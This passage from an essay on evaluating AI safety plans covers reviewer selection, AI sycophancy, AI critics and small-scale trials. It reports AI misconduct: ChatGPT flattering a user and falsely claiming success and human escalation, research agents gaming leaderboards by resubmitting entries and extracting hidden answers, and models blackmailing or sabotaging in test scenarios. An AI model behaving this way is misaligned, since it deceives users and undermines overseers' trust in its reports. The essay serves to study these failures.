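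An author's qualifications can therefore affect the starting probability that a plan is sound, but they don't settle the question. Talking with the author about the plan is more informative. For example, a funder could ask whoever proposed the admission penalty what happens if the graders start missing more mistakes. Someone who understands the algebra for step 1 will answer that the model then has less reason to list its own mistakes. A good answer is only weak evidence that the plan is sound, because people often understand the algebra in their own unsound plans. The funder should treat a bad answer as a stronger warning, since somebody will have to adapt the plan when conditions change.

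### Whom to ask when people disagree about who the experts are

AI safety has no equivalent of the licence a patient can check when choosing a heart surgeon, and people who disagree about a plan often disagree about whose opinion counts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed the similar problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and identified five kinds of evidence that could help.

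| Evidence | What a novice can look for | Difficulty with new safety plans |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether each expert answers the other's objections | A skilled debater can seem right without being right. |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether they reached the same view on their own | People in a small field often learned from the same few researchers. |
| Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and posts | Who vouches for this person, and for what skill | The people vouching may belong to one side of the dispute. |
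| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert, and whether they have a rival plan | Almost everyone who knows the subject has some stake in it. |
| Track record | Past judgements that anyone could later check | Predictions about rare disasters seldom come due. |

Goldman argues that extra supporters count only if they could have noticed a mistake. If ten people believe whatever their teacher believes, their agreement adds no support to the teacher's opinion, because they would have agreed even if the teacher were wrong.

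Alvin Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. A layperson can't check the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens. Hardly anyone has such a record of predicting which safety plans will work. Many people do have a record of finding faults in other people's plans, and anyone can check that record when the faults are easy to demonstrate. As with codebreakers, their objections are more informative than their approval.

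Academic rank is a poor guide to who will review well. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 306 reviewers for a medical journal, using editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Neither rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who wrote good reviews. *Peer Review*, an overview of the subject, repeats their suggestion that journals should routinely rate reviews instead. However, *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data in which reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology received better ratings.

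Expertise in one subject can also mislead people about another. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who judge questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, against the views of medical experts. Trespassers may lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it, and their success elsewhere can keep them from noticing. He adds that many important questions belong to several fields at once, so anyone who tries to answer them alone will trespass.

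The admission penalty is a question of that kind. An engineer who trains language models knows a lot about steps 2 and 3 but may know nothing about why nurses ignore alarms. A doctor may understand why nurses ignore alarms but know nothing about those steps. A funder who asks either of them whether the whole plan will work is asking for a judgment that is partly outside their expertise.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to rely less on experts' standing in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it, a listener should trust the geologist more. Suppose instead that the listener has heard the full argument for a claim and can judge it. Then the identity of the speaker should make no further difference:

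P(claim is true | argument and speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky argues that a speaker's reputation is useful only as a clue to whether a good argument exists, but he admits that this is never completely true in practice. A better-informed speaker is more likely to know of contrary evidence, which a listener can't discover just by examining the argument.

The speaker's standing therefore matters more for some parts of the plan than for others. A funder who has worked through the algebra for step 1 can ignore whether a professor or a student wrote it. But when an engineer warns that models trained this way usually learn a few stock apologies, much of the evidence is the engineer's memory of earlier projects. The funder can't inspect that memory, so the engineer's track record matters.

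### Three reviewers for the admission penalty

A funder can use this to pick reviewers without first deciding who the real experts on AI safety are.

1. For each step of the plan, write down what kind of experience would help someone find a fault in it.
2. Look for people with that experience and a record that others can check.
3. Ask about money, friendships and rival plans. Leave out anyone who gains if the plan goes ahead.
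4. Choose people who did not learn the subject from one another.
5. Give each candidate a short paid trial on a two-page plan with planted errors.
6. Have the reviewers write their answers separately before they talk.

The funder need not exclude rivals at stage 3. They have good reason to look hard for flaws, as rivals did in the AES contest, and the funder can check any specific flaw they report. The trial at stage 5 measures a candidate's skill directly, so it seems a better guide than rank. It should include at least one subtle error, because almost everyone will find the obvious ones.

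For the admission penalty, the funder might end up with these three.

| Reviewer | Question | Answer that would count against the plan |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who has broken other people's training methods | What habit other than honesty would let a model pass the tests in steps 2 and 3? | A specific habit that the planned tests would not detect |
| A researcher who knows the ELK proposals and the work that followed | Which earlier proposal is most like this one, and what defeated it? | The same counterexample still works |
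| A researcher who has studied automatic warnings in hospitals | When staff saw warnings this long and this frequent, how often did they act on them? | Staff soon ignored them, and the trial in step 5 is too short to notice |

Each question asks about something the reviewer has had a chance to learn, and a specific answer gives the funder something to check. The habit the engineer suggests can be tested in a new experiment. The ELK researcher can point to the old proposal, and the hospital researcher to the studies. Because none of them has to score the plan out of ten, a dislike of unusual ideas is less likely to affect the result.

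The funder can also use the reviews to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two reviewers who have read the same document independently, the estimate is

total flaws = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

If reviewer A finds six flaws, reviewer B finds five, and three of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. The reviewers have found eight different flaws between them, so about two remain.

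This works only if all the flaws are about equally easy to find. In the earlier example with three easy errors and six hard ones, two reviewers who each find 2.58 on average share about 1.5 of them, so the formula gives about four errors instead of nine. The result is best read as a minimum. If it is well above the number of errors found, the plan needs more review, but a low estimate doesn't show that review can stop. The method is suited to two people with similar knowledge reading the same material, so the funder would need a second engineer to apply it to steps 2 and 3.

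None of the three reviewers can confirm the part of step 4 that concerns mistakes nobody can detect. The ELK researcher can say whether the theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers the latest version of the plan, and whether anyone has found a way around it. If the researcher knows of none, the funder should record that part of step 4 as unsupported, even if all three reviewers like the plan.

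## When an AI system wrote the plan or praised it

Good human reviewers are scarce, so many authors show their plan to an AI system first. The system may find a real error within minutes, or it may keep agreeing with an unsound plan for weeks. The result depends partly on the system and partly on how the author asks.

### How a long conversation creates false confirmation

A chatbot produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, and some chatbots also draw on earlier conversations. If an author has spent two hours describing the admission penalty as a breakthrough, a reply that agrees fits that text better than one that calls the penalty a mistake. Training adds to this effect because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like praise. Researchers call the resulting habit of agreeing with users sycophancy.

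The chatbot can also turn an author's vague thought into formulas, computer code and numbered results. These used to be a sign that someone had worked the idea out, because they took effort to produce.

An author who still has doubts and asks the chatbot "Am I fooling myself?" gets a fluent explanation of why they are not. If the chatbot would give that answer whether or not the plan was sound, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Fifty such answers also have a combined ratio of 1, though they may feel like overwhelming support.

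### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the next three weeks. Brooks had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. He spent 300 hours in the conversation and wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million in reply.

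When Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Together they developed a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to break standard encryption with the theory. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported success, and Brooks could not tell that the report was false. He believed the world's computer security was at risk and wrote to security professionals and government agencies. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were.

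Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He finally described the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which called the chance that it was real "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

A small test of 2025 models suggests that Gemini's first answer was sceptical because Brooks had presented the whole story at once, in a new conversation, and not simply because Gemini was a better judge. The reporters gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to a version of Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and had each write the next reply. Both models went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started.

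Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after Brooks had seen through the theory, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claim convincing enough to check with the company. When a chatbot says it has tested a plan, an author should therefore ask for the files and rerun the code.

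OpenAI said that the conversation was with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress. Brooks is suing the company (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

### How often AI systems agree with false claims

Brooks is one case, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Clegg's *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* describes a simulation study in which every language model tested failed, to some extent, to challenge delusional statements. Researchers can measure the problem more exactly in mathematics, because they can choose claims they know to be false.

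*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement. GPT-5, the best of eleven models, supplied a "proof" 28.5 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, 70.1 per cent. If a model always wrote a proof when the claim was true, a proof from GPT-5 would have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 (1/0.285) as evidence for the claim, and one from DeepSeek-V3.1 a ratio of only 1.4.

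The models accepted false claims most often when the mathematics was hard for them. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21 per cent of the false claims when it could solve the original problem and 47 per cent when it could not. An author who asks a model about a new plan is more likely to be asking about a problem the model cannot solve.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the false claims, it tried to prove more than half of them. When they asked it to disprove the same claims, it tried to do so 98 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they edited the conversation so that a false theorem seemed to be the model's own earlier suggestion. The strongest models were largely unaffected, but the weaker ones accepted the theorem up to 15.6 percentage points more often.

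The problem decreased when models were told to check the claim before proving it, by 34 points in DeepSeek-V3.1's case. It hardly helped to ask models how confident they were.

The best systems have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests models on false claims taken from recent research, such as conjectures that a new paper has disproved. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. In the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 responses. It called the claim false in 77 and admitted in the other 91 that it could not prove it.

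Other current systems do worse. A model that always admitted failure would get two-thirds of the points, but Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40 and 54 per cent on the three latest editions. The test is also easier than *BrokenMath*, because the instruction to "try to prove" each claim makes failure an acceptable answer. It uses single requests, so GPT-6 Astra's good result does not show how the model would treat an enthusiastic author after weeks of conversation.

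### Asking a system that has not heard the story

A LessWrong user, eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, wrote a procedure for people who believe that they have made a discovery with an AI system's help. (An LLM is a large language model.) Its main steps are these:

1. Open a leading AI system that has not discussed the idea, preferably from a new account, and switch off memory and personalisation.
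2. Decide how much weight its answer will carry before seeing it.
3. Attach a description of the idea with the evidence, and ask for a critical analysis without saying that the work is yours.
4. Write down a prediction that could turn out false, register it publicly with the planned analysis, and run the experiment.

The suggested request asks whether the work is valid and new, and whether its mathematics is right. It mentions that some people do real research with AI systems while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. It ends by asking for an email to the author, which implies the author is someone else.

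If the answer is critical, eggsyntax warns against taking it back to the first system, which will probably explain the criticism away. The new system may also start explaining it away if the author argues with it for long enough.

Deciding in advance how much weight to give an AI system's verdict keeps an author from calling praise decisive and criticism a misunderstanding. Suppose the author expects a fresh system to reject 60 per cent of unsound plans and 10 per cent of sound ones. A favourable answer has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, and would raise a 2 per cent chance that the plan is sound to about 4 per cent. A rejection would lower it to about 0.3 per cent. An author who writes these numbers down before asking can see that even high praise should change little.

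Some readers thought the procedure could discourage good work. One pointed out that much sound science begins without a precise hypothesis or an experiment, as when people build new instruments, collect observations, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. This reader feared that newcomers would see the requirements as a way to shut them out. Another recognised their own project in the list of warning signs, felt crushed, and thought that people with sensible ideas might give up.

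The author agreed with much of this but kept the requirements, because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. Many of the projects make more basic mistakes, such as adding quantities in different units. The author also found that AI systems given the suggested request still tended to give projects the benefit of the doubt. An addendum says that an idea shouldn't be dismissed just because an AI system was involved. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example.

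Requiring a prediction is easier to defend for a safety plan than for science in general, where someone can build a telescope without predicting what it will show, because a safety plan already includes the claim that a harm will not happen. Someone whose unconventional plan fails these steps can keep working on it, as long as nobody depends on it yet.

### What AI critics find and miss

An AI system can be a good critic when it is no longer flattering an author. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Human reviewers for the *BMJ* found less than a third of the major errors planted in different papers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so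 a system that objected to every sentence would have scored close to 100.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) instead used 29 real errors from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. Google's tool, which makes a model do much more work on each paper, found 89.7 per cent of them, while the underlying model alone found just over half. Google was testing its own product, and the errors were already public, so the model's training data might have included some of them.

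Finding one serious error is easier than finding all of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from a model developer, tested eleven models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 46 per cent of the papers, and no other model did so in more than a quarter. The average model found half of the issues in formal results but only 35 per cent of the places where the prose overstated the mathematical results. Models also often misjudged how serious an issue was.

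Missing information is even harder to catch. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system caught were all places where the altered paper left out something from the original.

These weaknesses matter for safety plans. An AI critic has a good chance of noticing that the algebra for the admission penalty assumes graders accept every true admission. It is less likely to notice that the plan has no test for mistakes nobody can detect, or that the experiments can't support everything claimed in the summary.

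The way people use a critic affects what it finds. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false step can leave every later step of a proof locally valid, so the proof looks correct on the surface. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, argues that plausible passages hide such flaws when a model judges the proof as a whole, and got better results by having the model check each step separately. A critic should also find more flaws in the admission penalty if it checks each of the five steps separately.

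It also helps to ask a model for verification instead of a general review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking for verification raised one older model's detection rate from 14 to 25 per cent in one set of tests. Neither of the two models tested detected any case where someone had reversed the direction of a trend.

A second model can catch many errors that the first one misses. The systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of the 100 errors because they missed partly different ones. Choosing the model that is best at solving problems may not be enough, since *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models that were better at writing proofs were not always better at checking them.

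### Testing a critic by planting errors

A funder who wants to use an AI critic can measure how well it detects flaws. Suppose the funder collects 30 short passages from old safety plans that specialists have checked. Ten stay as they are. In another ten, a colleague inserts an error, such as a reversed inequality or a conclusion stronger than the data support. In the last ten, the colleague deletes an assumption the argument needs. The critic sees each passage in a new conversation, with the same request and no hint that anyone has changed anything.

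| Passages | Critic reports a serious fault | Critic reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unchanged | 1 | 9 |
| 10 with an inserted error | 8 | 2 |
| 10 with a deleted assumption | 2 | 8 |

In these invented results, the critic reports no problem for 90 per cent of good passages and 20 per cent of passages with an inserted error, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. It also reports no problem for 80 per cent of passages with a deleted assumption, which gives a ratio of only about 1.1. If every unsound plan had the kind of error that was inserted, a clean report would raise the chance that a plan is sound from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent. If every unsound plan were instead missing an assumption, a clean report would hardly change that chance. The funder should therefore use the critic to check what the plan says and ask people to look for anything it omits.

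The funder needs the unchanged passages to tell a careful critic from one that always complains. The colleague should also read each complaint and count it only if it identifies the right fault. Ten passages of each kind give only a rough estimate, and the colleague can plant only the sort of error they can imagine.

False alarms cost time, but they do limited harm when the critic gives a specific reason that a person can check.

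### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

AI systems, such as Anthropic's automated researchers, now also produce safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them.

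Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. If people reward AI systems for answers that look right to them, the systems will learn those errors. Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in research done by AI may be harder to find. They have not measured the difference, so each reason needs to be examined separately.

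**Training for approval.** Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a system's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80, and training removes 72 of those 80. Reviewers would now catch only 8 of the remaining 28, so the average error is much harder to spot. But 20 errors get past reviewers with or without the training. The danger grows only if training also hides errors that reviewers would have caught, for example by teaching the system to write more persuasively. That is plausible, though GPT-6 Astra's results on false theorems suggest that training can also make a system more candid where somebody knows the right answer.

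**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI system might make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers can add such a mistake to a checklist once they know about it. Unfamiliar mistakes should therefore become less of a concern as people gain experience with a system, then somewhat more of a concern when a new system replaces it.

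A future system might base a plan on concepts that no human understands. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof either, but people could check its short statement and let software check the rest. This is rarely possible for a safety plan, because there is usually no statement that captures the whole claim.

Copies of one model share their training, so they may share a false assumption and make similar errors. If ten papers by these copies all rely on that assumption, they support a plan much less than ten independent papers would. The same problem affects any set of correlated checks.

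**Volume.** AI systems can produce more research than people have time to read, and a hurried reviewer misses more.

The best evidence on these last two comes from research runs. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a more direct experiment, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Repeating it with human-written papers would show whether errors in AI research are harder to spot than errors in human research.

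### How researchers misread three automated runs

Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which studies automated research, examined the logs of three runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, typically for about 16 hours, and submitted about 200 results. A scoring program ranked the results on a leaderboard. To see what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its goal.

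In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The researcher in charge knew the task well and reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The scores also rose steadily. But the researcher had missed that two agents cheated. One abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, because the scoring was noisy and the leaderboard counted only the best result. The cheating did not spoil the run as a whole.

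In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents soon found that the same text could get very different scores, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score. After the team told them to try something new, they went back to resubmitting the same text. When the team repeated the task with another Claude model, the researcher dismissed the whole run, and this time missed some real work by one agent, which had collected and analysed data from the Alignment Forum.

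So the researchers erred in both directions. Arcadia Impact suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect to find. The agents' language added to the problem. One agent in the second and most successful run wrote that its result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The agents in that run had reached the top score immediately and then designed harder tests for themselves.

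These runs support the worry about volume, since even informed researchers could not absorb a few hundred results. They also support the worry about similar errors, because repeat runs arrived at the same strategies and failures even when the team switched from one Claude model to another. But three runs chosen as illustrations cannot show how often this happens, and the team relied partly on the agents' reports about themselves. The third task also required the agents to argue for a given conclusion, which may have encouraged them to cheat.

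The same kind of cheating could make the admission penalty look sound. Suppose AI agents submit 200 versions of the scoring formula, and the models trained on them all have a true admission rate of 88 per cent of their mistakes, just below the author's target of 90. If each test contains 1,000 mistakes, each version has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the target by luck, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. A funder who sees only the best-scoring version would conclude that the plan had passed.

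The funder can guard against this by asking how many versions the agents tried and testing the winner once more on questions nobody has used for scoring. A version that really admits 88 per cent would again have only a 3 per cent chance of passing. The funder can also read some submissions chosen at random instead of those the agents recommend. If 10 of the 200 involve cheating, a random 20 will include at least one about two times in three. A near-copy may still look like honest work unless the reader compares it with the others.

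## Small trials when the plan cannot be tried in full

Retesting a winning formula on unused questions is a small trial of the plan. Nobody can fully test the admission penalty, the invented plan to make a language model list its own mistakes, because part of it concerns mistakes nobody can detect. But its author can try it on a smaller model, on mistakes a colleague has planted, and on questions somebody else chose. Such trials give the plan a partial track record, which is stronger evidence the closer the trials are to real use.

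### Four kinds of small trial

Small models are cheap to train, so little is lost if the plan fails on one. The author could apply the penalty to models of three sizes and see whether the share of admitted mistakes rises or falls with size. A steady fall would be a serious warning about the full-sized model. A rise would be encouraging, but a larger model might also learn something the small ones couldn't, such as which mistakes the graders tend to miss.

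Planted flaws can test the plan as well as reviewers and AI critics. Suppose a colleague trains a model to give wrong doses for 40 rare drugs whose right doses it already knows, and the graders have no information about those drugs. The author then applies the penalty, and the colleague counts how many of the 40 mistakes the model admits. Neither graders nor users could detect these mistakes, so this trial tests the doubtful fourth step more closely than ordinary test questions do. If the model admits only 5, the plan probably has a serious problem. If it admits 36, the penalty works on planted mistakes. It may work less well on natural ones, since OpenAI's models confessed less often when they had failed through confusion.

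Anthropic describes a related technique, introspection adapters, which trains a language model to report behaviours it picked up in later training. The technique also worked on models with very different kinds of training. Researchers can check these reports when they know what they trained the model to do.

In a hidden test, someone other than the plan's author chooses the questions and keeps them secret. If the plan does much worse on these than on the author's own questions, the author has probably fitted the plan to the questions they knew.

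Predictions written down before each trial show whether the author understands when the method works. Suppose the author tries the penalty on twelve new subjects and it works on nine. Someone who predicted success every time would be right nine times. An author who was right eleven times must have foreseen at least two of the three failures, and so knows something about the method's limits.

### From small models to a production model

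Anthropic's April 2026 study of automated researchers shows how much of a good result can disappear as conditions change. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how much of a performance gap each method recovered:

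share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The "best score" is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the best score is 80, a student that scores 75 has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

In the main task, models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 per cent for about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the AI agents could invent new methods and check their scores without limit.

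The researchers then applied the agents' best method to two other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in judging answers to mathematical problems and 47 per cent in judging computer code, still double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

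Finally, the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had recovered 78 per cent on the small models. If the report is right, the study never tried the 97 per cent method at full scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial failed because they drew out the large model's opinions too crudely, by asking only for a one-letter choice between two replies. One failed attempt doesn't make small trials useless, but a funder should not treat 97 per cent on small models as a forecast for a large one.

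The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

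A hidden test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Wen and colleagues included test questions that differed from the training questions, but some shortcuts worked on those too because the same patterns held there. They therefore recommend trying new methods on entirely different datasets.

### The August follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study with better safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, the agents could see their scores on three to five sets of public tests. Another test was hidden, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to its data.

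Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. Nobody could change the paper once the results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation afterwards. This is weaker than a prediction, because the agent didn't have to say how well the method would do.

For all ten behaviours, the method that did best on the public tests also improved the model's score on the hidden one. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in nearly all trials with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations and tries to provoke another into behaving badly. When agents aimed at a single public test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of public tests seems to matter too.

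All ten trained models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, but all ten passed the check for side effects. With only 200 test prompts, the check could rule out only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A reader told only that the methods passed might wrongly conclude that they did no damage.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

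To address the question of scale, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 test more than 50 sets of training data on a large model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, in about 60 hours. Anthropic reports that the best set closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Both figures come from Petri, the same test Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on, so showing that the two versions behave about equally well would require a different test.

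### A better score without a better model

A test can stop being informative when developers train a model on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's models. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22 per cent of trials.

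The obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI system behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the system also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, even though it looked successful. The models had improved mainly in situations like those they had practised. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

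Another set of examples worked better. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the model had nothing to gain by behaving badly. The team got the same improvement on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much material, and the resulting model did best overall on a separate assessment. Because the advice looked so unlike the tests, the model must have learned something more general than how to handle the test situations.

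The admission penalty's author could easily make the first of these mistakes. Suppose the model misses some errors on questions that only specialists can mark, and the author adds similar questions to the training set. The score on step 4 would probably improve, but it would no longer show whether the habit extends to mistakes unlike those in the training.

### What a run without failures can show

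Even a good hidden test says little about rare failures. Suppose a plan fails in a share p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same approximation gave the upper limit on the success rate in the contest with 197 failed entries.

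After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so they need about 47,000 trials. A hospital that asked the model 10,000 questions a day could still be acting on an unlisted mistake every day.

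The trials must also resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions are closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and questions from medical exams may leave out the odd cases that doctors are most likely to ask about. Testers also have to recognise failures, so the rule doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can detect.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and nuclear plants. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

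t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of it lasting a billion more hours, testers would already need to have watched it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years.

An observer who has other reasons to trust the program can start from a higher estimate, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons. In one of their examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing must essentially believe in that chance before the test begins. A good record with the same development method is one possible reason for trust. But even if all ten earlier products met their targets, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 per cent, of falling short.

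Some engineers respond by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection than that must have separate safety mechanisms.

Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the fixed limits on what testing can show that some readers had attributed to them, because those limits depend on the system and the evidence available.

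### Testing the training process in many simulated worlds

Simulation can also test how developers train a model. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), a short talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes judging the training process instead of the finished model. Researchers would build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants, and run the same training program in every one. They would let events play out, even disasters that nobody could risk in reality. A rule written for each world would decide whether the resulting model had failed.

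A simulated world would suit a test of the admission penalty well. Its designers could decide which drugs damage the liver and let the graders in that world know only some of these facts. They would then train a model there with the penalty and see whether the model lists mistakes that no grader could find. The designers could detect these mistakes because they made up the facts.

The 3/n rule applies to worlds as well as questions. If the process succeeds in 60 independently chosen worlds, the upper limit on its failure rate among worlds of that kind is 5 per cent. Each trial is expensive because it requires training a new model.

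The guarantee covers only worlds drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. Kalai, whose talk presents the idea without results, acknowledges that researchers would have to choose the worlds so that the real one could plausibly be among them. He argues that a wide range of simulations is still better than a single one, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. But worlds built by the same team may share an error. If every simulated drug has a simple effect, for example, success in 60 worlds shows little about real medicine, where effects are often complicated.

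### Parnas and missile defence

Long before modern AI, people argued about a plan that nobody could rehearse. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Its software would have to spot an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned from a panel advising the project.

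*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), a set of essays Parnas submitted with his resignation, argues that nobody could justifiably trust the proposed missile-defense software. Its designers could not know what the enemy's weapons and decoys would be like, and the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed, and a war would end before programmers could repair anything. The essays add that even minor changes to aircraft software require ground tests and then flights that closely imitate battle, yet faults still appear in combat.

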